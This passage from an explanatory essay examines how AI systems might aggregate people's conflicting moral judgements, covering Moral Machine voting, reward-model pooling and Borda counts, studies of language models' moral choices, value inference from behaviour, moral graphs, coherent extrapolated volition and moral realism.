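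Kim and colleagues reject the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed values, because whole societies have condoned slavery and racism. They point out that a population may value the members of some ethnic group less. The designers of the Moral Machine left ethnicity out of their dilemmas, so the system could not learn this prejudice. But that was itself an ethical decision, which they could not have derived from the votes. Once they exclude one preference on moral grounds, they need a reason to accept the others, such as visitors' preference for athletes over overweight people.

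Noothigattu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their system would put only legal options to a vote, and only after every technical way of avoiding harm had failed. It could also incorporate ethical principles if people agreed on any, but they proposed voting because ethicists have not agreed.

There is also a democratic case for voting that does not depend on the majority being right. If people disagree about whom a car should spare, giving everyone an equal say may be the fairest way to choose a policy. However, this case requires a real vote. The visitors chose to take part in a website designed to study how people make moral decisions, and those who described themselves in its trolley survey were mostly young men. Visitors who answered consistently also had more influence on the average. Kim and colleagues are right that the system's output does not establish which outcome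 is ethical, and the way the researchers collected the answers also weakens the case for treating it as a fair procedure.

### One model trained on everyone's choices

Noothigattu and colleagues at least began with a model of each person. Developers of chatbots often skip that step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a program called a reward model learns to give each response a score. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula for the probability that somebody chooses response *a* over response *b* is

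1 / (1 + e^(−(score of *a* − score of *b*)))

The reward model is trained on everyone's choices together, with no record of who made which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. It includes anything that affects a choice but is absent from the data, such as the person's identity or a momentary lapse of attention.

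They proved that, with enough data and every pair compared equally often, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count. Here, an option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. In the example with the bridge, 60% of people prefer doing nothing to diverting and 60% prefer it to pushing, so its average is 60%. Diverting gets 40% against doing nothing and 100% against pushing, so its average is 70%. The model therefore scores diverting highest, and anyone can change the result by adding or removing comparisons with pushing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also warns that training can select an option other than the one that would beat every other head to head.

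In the majority cycle, each option gets two thirds of the votes against one rival and one third against the other, so the method gives all three the same score. The model would therefore predict an even split on every pair, as if everyone chose at random, even though each person has a firm ranking.

People can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 people who want the bystander to do nothing pretend to prefer pushing to diverting, pushing rises to 100 points and diverting falls to 80. Doing nothing keeps its 120 points and wins.

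Siththaranjan and colleagues found that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the learned scores generally rank the options by average utility. So pooling answers does little harm if people share values and differ only through random noise, but it becomes a problem when their values differ.

The researchers imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Their mild preference outweighs the great benefit to a minority, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average utilities from such comparisons, because the data may look the same whether low-income students find the information slightly useful or life-changing.

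Doubt can supply part of the missing information. Suppose the 60 people who prefer A by 1 unit and the 40 who prefer B by 5 all choose according to the formula above. Those who prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B choose B more than 99% of the time. A gets 44% of all choices, so the model correctly scores B higher, but only by 0.24 units, while the difference in average utility is 1.4 units. If the groups contain 70 and 30 people instead, A gets 51% of the choices and the model gets the order wrong, because B is still better by an average of 0.8 units.

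Social choice theorists measure this kind of loss by dividing the highest total utility available by the total that a rule achieves. If the 70 people get 1 unit each from A and nothing from B, and the 30 get 5 units each from B and nothing from A, choosing A gives 70 units where B would have given 150, a ratio of about 2.1. A rule's distortion is the largest such ratio across all allowed populations.

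*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) applies this measure to the training of AI systems. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a related result, that the gap between pooled training and the average of individual choice probabilities depends on how widely preferences vary. The size of the loss in practice seems to be in dispute. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a 2026 paper titled "Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner" (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback).

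Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the model to estimate a range of values for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on people's choices between chatbot responses. Some people had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the training data did not show which criterion each person had used. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in estimated value for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two combined.

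The drop shows that the method can detect a conflict that wasn't specified in advance. But if each person answers only once, a wide range of values could still reflect either disagreement or doubt.

### An early utility model

Some researchers removed disagreement from their data. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, had workers write pairs of short scenarios and rank them by how pleasant they would be for a typical American. Other workers then ranked the same scenarios, and the researchers discarded those that caused substantial disagreement. They used the remaining pairs, about 23,000, to train language models to give any scenario a utility.

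The best model ranked about 82% of ordinary test pairs correctly and 67% of the harder ones. The researchers looked more closely at the values from another, called RoBERTa-large:

| Scenario | Utility |
|---|---|
| I won $100,000 | 15.2 |
| I won $101,000 | 14.9 |
| I won $101,101 | 11.5 |
| My cup is half full | 0.2 |
| My cup is half empty | −1.7 |

The model also rated the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. In a version of Switch with three people on the main track, it scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and not pulling it at −7.9.

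These models are long out of date, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. But the example shows why a complete set of numbers is not necessarily a coherent value function. A ranking by number can't contain a cycle, so the model's ranking was consistent in Arrow's sense even when it gave a larger prize a lower number than a smaller one. The model also gave numbers to disputed cases, even though they were excluded from its training data. It had learned from pairs on which people agreed about what was pleasant for one person, and it applied this to a choice between killing one person and letting three die.

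### Models that seem surer than people

Later language models can discuss both sides of a dilemma, but their choices may still vary less than people's. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu's *Crocodile Tears* tested four of these models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 times each in April 2025. In "tragic" trade-offs, the model had to choose between two important moral values. For example, the head of a company could afford safer working conditions or less pollution, but not both. In "taboo" trade-offs, the choice was between a moral value and something like profit.

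The models rated the tragic trade-offs as much harder than the taboo ones, 4.7 against 2.3 on average. But they chose the same side in 52 of 60 tragic trials, favouring worker safety over pollution control, or flood prevention over job training. Hubbard and colleagues report that people in earlier research split roughly evenly. The title of their paper reflects their suspicion that the models only appear to agonise.

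One simpler explanation is that the models may have tended to pick whichever option came first. The side they favoured was listed as option 1, and they also favoured option 1 in routine trade-offs with no moral value at stake, choosing it 26 times and option 2 only 3 times. Another is that a difficult choice can still be predictable. A parent might find it agonising to choose which of two relatives to rescue from a fire and still choose her child every time.

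Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared models with people on the kind of kidney choices described earlier. They asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between patients in 14 pairs, and repeated the set 60 times with each model. People went against the majority's choice for a pair in 17.3% of their responses. For the models, the figure was between 0.2% and 6.2%, measured against each model's own usual choice. The models rarely chose a coin flip when offered one, and rewording that option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

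One objection to comparing a model asked 60 times with a group of people is that a single person would also answer more uniformly than a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison matters if one system is going to advise everybody, which seems right. If 83% of people would choose a certain patient and a hospital's software recommends that patient every time, nobody who relies on it will learn that about one person in six would have chosen differently.

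The models did more than exaggerate the majority's view. Another test used 289 people's comparisons of eight imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking and health. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but sometimes favoured an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always favoured the lighter drinker. Most people's values are more complex than a rule in which a difference in age always outweighs even a large difference in health.

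Further training on human choices helped in some respects. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on those people's remaining decisions. The most accurate model improved from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. When the data included coin flips, the models also learned to flip coins, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. If people flip 30% of the time, as in the smaller survey described earlier, a program that flipped at random would be wrong on about 70% of its flips. By that comparison, the models had learned that people are sometimes undecided, but not much about when.

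### Ways to keep the disagreement

A system could predict the distribution of people's answers to a question instead of giving one answer. For example, it could report that people are almost evenly split on pushing in Footbridge. Researchers can check that prediction against a survey, but it doesn't determine what the bystander should do.

A system can turn a distribution of answers into a decision by drawing one person's answer at random and following it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a rule that gives people no reason to lie, since each answer is either followed exactly or has no effect. A minority of 40% would get its way 40% of the time, which may be fairer than never getting its way. In Footbridge, however, the large person's survival would depend on whose answer was drawn.

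Another possibility is to keep a separate model for each group, so that each user receives advice that fits their own group's values. This works for a question such as how to spend one's own money, but not for a driverless car, where a single decision affects both passengers and pedestrians. The designer still has to combine the groups' values, perhaps by choosing the option that is best for whichever group does worst. This protects minorities, but it can give them great power. If one option harms 99% of people by 1 unit each and another harms the remaining 1% by 2 units each, the rule chooses the first.

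The designer also has to decide which groups to use. Most of the variation in moral answers is within countries, so grouping by country, though an obvious choice, would hide it. A model of the average French respondent leaves out the differences among French people, just as a global model does. Models of smaller groups fit their members better but have fewer answers to learn from. With one model per person, the designer would again have the 1.3 million models that Noothigattu and colleagues found too slow to consult.

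Finally, a system can abstain when opinion is too divided. Going by the averages from the 42-country survey, a system that acted only on majorities of at least 75% would divert the boxcar in Switch but refer Loop and Footbridge to a person. Abstaining makes sense for allocating kidneys, since a hospital usually has time to hold a meeting or can agree to use a lottery. It makes less sense when delay determines the outcome. A program that declined to choose in Switch would leave the boxcar heading for the five people, the outcome most respondents rejected.

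## What disagreement shows about a single value function

Keeping a separate model for each group, or abstaining when opinion is divided, makes sense only if people's values really differ. If everyone has the same value function, many of their answers are mistakes, and a designer should correct them instead of preserving them.

### What error alone would predict

When researchers gave people the same six dilemmas a week apart, the two sets of answers were clearly correlated. We wouldn't expect this if everyone shared one value function and random slips caused all the differences between their answers. Everyone would then have the same probability of approving of the push in Footbridge, so a person's answer one week wouldn't help predict their answer the next.

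Some errors last longer than slips. If everybody overestimated a body's ability to stop a boxcar, more people would push someone in front of it, but this shared mistake would not make them disagree with each other. An error looks like disagreement only if it differs between people and persists within each person, as when somebody misreads a story the same way every time.

Misreadings probably don't explain all of the disagreement. Philosophers who took a side on Switch split in almost the same proportions as visitors to a website, though we would expect people who have studied the dilemmas to misread them less often. In the 45-country project, people who approved of the sacrifices also tended to agree with general statements in favour of instrumental harm, which contain no story details to misread. That link was only moderate, so misreadings may still explain some of the disagreement.

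### Shared values behind different answers

Someone who believes in a shared value function can reply that people who disagree have the same values but different factual beliefs, as the Yali and the Nicaraguan villagers perhaps did about the risk of revenge. People may also attend to different things. One respondent pictures the families of the five and another pictures the face of the man on the bridge, and each might switch answers after picturing what the other did. Or they may read the question differently, if one takes "should" to mean "must" and another takes it to mean "may".

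All of this surely happens, but the reply succeeds only if nothing else makes people disagree. A researcher could test this by asking participants how likely the push is to work and who else might get hurt, having them consider everyone involved, and spelling out what "should" means. If the reply is right, people who then match on all these points should almost never disagree.

One survey provides weak evidence that agreeing on the facts would not end moral disagreement. As part of AI Safety Camp, a 2022 research programme, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed 1,000 people in the United States about their moral beliefs and what would change them. Most of those who thought early abortion was not immoral said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. The researchers had chosen such facts by asking earlier participants what mattered to them.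 People are poor judges of what would change their minds, but if only a factual belief separated this group from people who think early abortion is immoral, we would expect more of them to say the evidence would change their view.

People may also share a rule that gives each of them a different goal. Two parents may both believe that parents should save their own child before two strangers. If both children are in danger, the parents agree about the rule, but each wants their own child saved. A shared function can represent this if it depends on who is choosing, but it won't determine which child a lifeguard should save.

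A defender can also appeal to more general values that people probably do share, such as that death is bad and fewer deaths are better. But a shared value function would have to include the weights people give these values too, and those seem to differ, as Carla's and Dan's did.

### Separating values from errors

The defender treats some of a person's behaviour as a sign of their values and attributes the rest to beliefs, inattention or mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine how to make this division. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a person's behaviour and tries to infer their reward function, a value function for the situations they face. The behaviour depends on this function and on a "planner", which stands for everything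 that turns values into actions, including biases.

Consider somebody who flips the switch but refuses to push. At least four accounts fit these answers equally well:

| Values | How the person turns them into answers |
|---|---|
| Deaths are bad, and pushing someone is a further harm | Picks the best option |
| Only the number of deaths matters | Picks the best option unless revulsion prevents it |
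| Deaths are good, and pushing someone is a further benefit | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing matters | Gives these answers out of habit |

Any values are compatible with any behaviour, because whatever values we attribute to a person, we can also suppose that they have a way of choosing actions that ignores those values and still produces the observed behaviour. Longer observation does not help, because this is true even if we know what the person would do in every situation. Asking people about their values does not help either, because their answers are also behaviour.

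When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe it. Every account has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The program for the account in which nothing matters is barely longer than that. The program for the account in which deaths are good is about as long as the program for the sensible one, because it only reverses the values and then reverses the choice. So we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

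A realistic account will probably be longer than the account in which nothing matters, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In experiments, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that the realistic account is longer as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest, but they would then have built the answer into the language.

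Nobody seriously thinks that people who save lives secretly love death. To rule this out, though, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. Several are available:

- People choose better options more often than worse ones, and their mistakes are random. The voting system for driverless cars and the usual reward models for chatbots rely on this. It excludes the love of death, but it also implies that anyone who keeps making the same mistake wants the result.
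- People have certain known biases, such as giving too little weight to the future. A program can then estimate the strength of each bias together with the person's values.
- People are right about their own mistakes. If a woman regrets an answer after learning a fact, her regret reveals what she valued all along. However, people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.
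- People are right about each other's mistakes. They often agree about who is behaving irrationally, which suggests that they already share some normative assumptions.

Most people would agree that question order should not affect whether a bystander may flip a switch, so treating order effects as errors is uncontroversial. Treating revulsion at pushing as an error is much more controversial. One researcher may call the revulsion a bias and conclude that the respondent values only lives, while another may call it a value and conclude that *f* is above 4. They can agree about every answer the respondent has given, and more answers will not settle their disagreement.

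### Whether one person has a complete value function

The search for a shared value function assumes that each person has a value function. Such a function must be complete, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Suppose Clara cannot say whether it is worse for one person to die or for twelve people each to lose a leg. If she thought the two were equally bad, she should also think that thirteen lost legs are worse than the death. But she may be unable to compare thirteen lost legs with the death either, in which case no set of numbers fits her values.

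Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument because it usually involves making one option slightly better. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used such an argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to defend incomparability, the idea that sometimes neither option is better and the two are not equal either. Either choice is then reasonable. His best-known example is the choice between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist.

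The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that such options are neither better, worse nor equal, but thinks we can still compare them, and calls them "on a par". Applied to Clara, her argument starts with one lost leg, which is clearly less bad than a death, and adds one leg at a time. A single extra leg seems too small a change to stop Clara from being able to compare the two, so she can presumably still compare twelve lost legs with a death. The argument's weakness is that it relies on many small steps, as the argument from torture to dust specks does, and somebody could reject one of them.

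Clara might also have an exact value function without knowing what it is. If she weights a leg at 0.08 of a death, then losing twelve legs is slightly less bad than a death and losing thirteen is slightly worse, but the difference is too small for her to notice. A researcher could look for this difference by asking her both questions many times, since she should choose to save the legs a little more often when there are thirteen. But detecting a rise from 50% to 52% would take roughly 10,000 answers to each question. Even then, the same rise could occur if she had no exact weight and settled on a slightly different one each time she answered.

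A simple way to represent incomparability is with a range of weights. Suppose Clara can say only that a lost leg is between 0.05 and 0.15 as bad as a death. Six lost legs are then less bad than a death at every weight in the range, and twenty-one are worse at every weight. With twelve, the total is between 0.6 and 1.8 deaths, so neither is definitely worse, and adding a thirteenth leg doesn't change that. Her choices are orderly, but they come from a family of value functions rather than a single one. A program that needs one weight has to pick it by some other rule, such as taking the middle of the range.

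Value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, can help explain why people find such comparisons hard. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality conflict and that no common measure settles every conflict between them. But having several values does not by itself make options incomparable. Someone might care about both lives and promises and always count a broken promise as a thousandth of a death. The lack of a fixed exchange rate causes trouble for a value function. This can happen even with a single value such as pleasure, if people cannot say how many mild pleasures equal one intense one.

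### Where a constructed function gets its authority

A constructed function always exists, unlike a shared one. A researcher could list all the outcomes alphabetically and number them in order. This would rank every pair without a cycle, though nobody would have a reason to follow the ranking. Arrow's conditions and Harsanyi's theorem exclude some rules, but the designer must still choose which of Arrow's conditions to drop or how much weight to give each person.

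A rule might have authority because it leads to morally correct decisions, as some people would say of following wise experts' advice. To check this, we would need another way of knowing which decisions are correct. A rule might also have authority because people consent to it. People who lose an election usually accept the result because they accept elections, and people who disagree about Footbridge might likewise agree on how to settle the matter. A majority cannot create this kind of authority by voting for majority rule, since those who object to majority rule would object to that vote too. Widespread agreement about the procedure would be more convincing.

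Hobbhahn and Landgrebe looked for such agreement in their first survey. About 20% of participants strongly agreed that early abortion was immoral and about 45% strongly disagreed. Participants then rated seven procedures for arriving at good social policy, including elected government, debate between well-intentioned experts, thinking for a long time, and maximising happiness. They rated them both for policy in general and for an imagined society in which everyone was very intelligent, well educated and keen to find the best solution. They also rated each procedure on the assumption that it would contradict their own views. Even when it contradicted their view on abortion, participants on average agreed with every procedure except following the opinions of friends and family.

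However, the seven procedures could easily give different results. Someone who approves of both elections and expert debate has not said which should prevail if voters and experts disagree, so people can approve of many procedures without yet agreeing on a rule. Most participants also expected each procedure to produce results a bit closer to their own views, and those who expected this more tended to approve more.

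Hobbhahn and Landgrebe then ran a second survey in which they tried to get people to disagree. Rewording the answers made little difference. But approval fell when they described in more detail how a procedure would contradict the participant's view on abortion, said that the decision-makers had different moral or political views, or reminded participants that people have flaws. People seem to judge a procedure partly by its results and by who runs it, so their consent may not last once they see the decisions.

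Approval was also much lower when "benevolent" AIs made the decisions instead of the imagined future humans, although the AIs were described as equally intelligent and well-meaning. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people will give power to a procedure as long as trustworthy humans control it. That is plausible, but participants may also have doubted that the AIs would be benevolent, just as some people doubt that a body would stop a boxcar.

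A third survey, also of 1,000 people, asked what instructions a powerful AI system should follow. Participants particularly disliked the instruction to do whatever its maker wanted. The most popular was to consider many possible outcomes and choose what seemed best for society. People may therefore prefer human decision-makers and still have views about how an AI system should decide if it has to.

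### Reconciling values without a single score

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, who used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans, wanted to avoid both voting on values and averaging them. They argue that people live in different circumstances and that an average discards what each has learned. Drawing on Chang and the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, and that matter in themselves. If someone starts with a slogan about abortion, the chatbot asks about choices they have made and what they noticed when making them, then summarises the answers on a card.

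The participants' cards become points in a "moral graph". A language model writes stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants say whether the person became wiser. If a majority says yes, an arrow connects the two values for that context. One value counts as wiser if it clarifies what was important about the other or balances it with something else that matters. The process produced 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers left out about 4% of conflicts because no value reconciled the two sides.

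The graph can give weight to experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. Among 60 participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the top when the researchers ranked values with PageRank, which gives a value more credit if the values it improves on have themselves improved on others. It slipped slightly when they ranked values by simply counting votes.

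Klingefjord and colleagues also report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 75% gained respect for the other participants. They found only one small cycle, in which each value was supposedly wiser than the next. Finding so few cycles is limited evidence of coherence, because 100 arrows can connect fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of values. The stories may also have swayed participants, since the model wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom.

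The graph still uses some voting and scoring. An arrow requires a majority, so the result leaves out a minority that thinks the change was for the worse. PageRank also gives each value a number, but the numbers only rank values within one context, so nobody has to say how many lost legs would outweigh informed autonomy.

The choice of questions may have made agreement easier. Participants considered what a chatbot should say to a Christian girl thinking about an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol. People who disagree about abortion can agree that the chatbot should help the girl think clearly and find wise people to talk to, because the chatbot doesn't have to decide for her. The bystander in Footbridge, by contrast, has to decide whether to push. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts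 can't be reconciled by any value, and suggest separate models or voting for those. They tested the process only in the United States and had not yet trained a model on the graph.

### Extrapolated volition

The moral graph records what people think is wiser now. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) instead proposes that a superintelligent AI system should work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. This is the best-known attempt to specify an idealised value function, although the result need not be complete.

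In the simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not really help him. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had wanted. Yudkowsky would therefore not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

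Three measures describe how reliable such a prediction is. "Spread" is how unpredictable the person's future wishes are, "muddle" is how much the person contradicts themselves, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain those future wishes to the person today. The system would look for wishes that cohere across people. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might not outweigh a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would require less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular future. If wishes were too chaotic to predict, the system should stop safely instead of guessing.

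Convergence would come partly from correcting factual errors and partly from people giving up motives they would not endorse. Past moral change offers some support, since people once regarded slavery as normal and now condemn it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, adds that the wishes don't have to converge on everything. Nearly everyone might want to avoid extinction but disagree about pizza toppings, and the system could act on the shared wish and leave the toppings to each person. People might also accept the method before knowing its results, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on how to measure it.

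Yudkowsky himself doubted that reflection would bring everyone to a single moral theory, and Arbital calls it unlikely that all humans have the same implicit moral questions. Reflection could also make people's values more consistent without making them more alike. After reflecting, Carla might fully endorse the concern for lives that makes her willing to push, and Dan might fully endorse his respect for rights. Professional philosophers still disagree about Switch after decades of argument, although that is a tiny part of the reflection Yudkowsky had in mind.

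Even if people did converge, the endpoint could depend on how they got there. Suppose Anna and Ben, who value a lost leg at −10 and −90, discuss it repeatedly. Each time, Anna moves 20% of the way towards Ben's view and Ben moves 40% of the way towards hers. They will eventually agree on about −37. If the percentages are swapped, they will agree on about −63. Either result would look like convergence through reflection, but they differ only because of who gives way more easily. Yudkowsky accepted that different ways of starting the process might lead to different stable endpoints, and thought this tolerable if the results were good.

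Part of the proposed value function is constructed in any case, because where idealised people still disagree, somebody has to decide how to compare the strength of one person's wishes with another's. Bargaining between them can go badly wrong. A 2023 note on Arbital describes people who negotiate knowing that, if talks fail, one randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If everyone else would create the best future, the expected value of failed talks is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The other 99% would then give up almost the entire future to avoid that risk.

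It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against convergence. According to Arbital, if people's extrapolated wishes failed to cohere even about avoiding extinction, we should suspect the method of extrapolation. That is reasonable for such an extreme case, but if we blamed the method for every failure to converge, we would no longer be testing whether people would converge. The system also can't always leave disputed matters to individuals, as it could with pizza. If idealised people still disagree about Footbridge, leaving the decision to the bystander would make the large person's life depend on the bystander's values.

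Yudkowsky wrote that a coherent extrapolated volition "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

### Disagreement and moral truth

Some people would say that the correct value function does not depend on what anyone wants, even after ideal reflection. Moral realists believe there are moral truths of this kind. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that moral disagreement is evidence against such truths. Scientists also disagree, but usually because their evidence is inadequate, so their disagreement does not have the same implication. Mackie thought moral disagreement is better explained by people's different ways of life. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than having chosen monogamy because they saw that it was right.

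The differences between countries in trolley answers fit this explanation fairly well. People are more willing to sacrifice one person in countries where it is easier to form new relationships. If the correlation is causal, it is hard to see why easier relationships would help people perceive moral truth. But social conditions may affect only how willing people are to act, or to admit that they would. The fact that people in different countries rank the trolley cases in the same order does not refute Mackie, because people could share emotional reactions that don't reflect moral truth.

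Realists can reply that societies apply the same basic principles to different circumstances. Two societies could share a principle of saving lives, yet one might refuse a sacrifice because it would start a feud, while the other allows it because it would not. Mackie anticipated this reply and answered that people mostly respond directly to particular acts rather than deriving their judgements from general principles, and that their responses differ. The trolley evidence partly supports him, since many people object to pushing before they can state a principle that explains why.

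Realists can also reply that people may disagree because some are ignorant, biased or self-interested. Slaveholders profited from believing that slavery was acceptable, so their disagreement with abolitionists is poor evidence that the question had no true answer. This reply works less well for Footbridge, where respondents gain nothing from the stranger's death and most of the relevant facts are in the story. Realists could still say that the question is difficult, as some mathematical questions are, and that philosophers have not worked on it for long. They can add that philosophers also disagree about Mackie's argument. If persistent disagreement showed that a question had no true answer, there would be no true answer about whether his argument succeeds.

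These replies make it reasonable to believe in moral truth despite widespread disagreement, but they don't help us find it in survey data. If pushing the large person is wrong, it is wrong even though about half of respondents chose it, and it would still be wrong if 90% had. Averaging everyone's answers would only mix correct judgements with mistaken ones. A realist who wants to use the survey needs an independent reason to trust some respondents more than others, and people who disagree about pushing will probably disagree about whom to trust.
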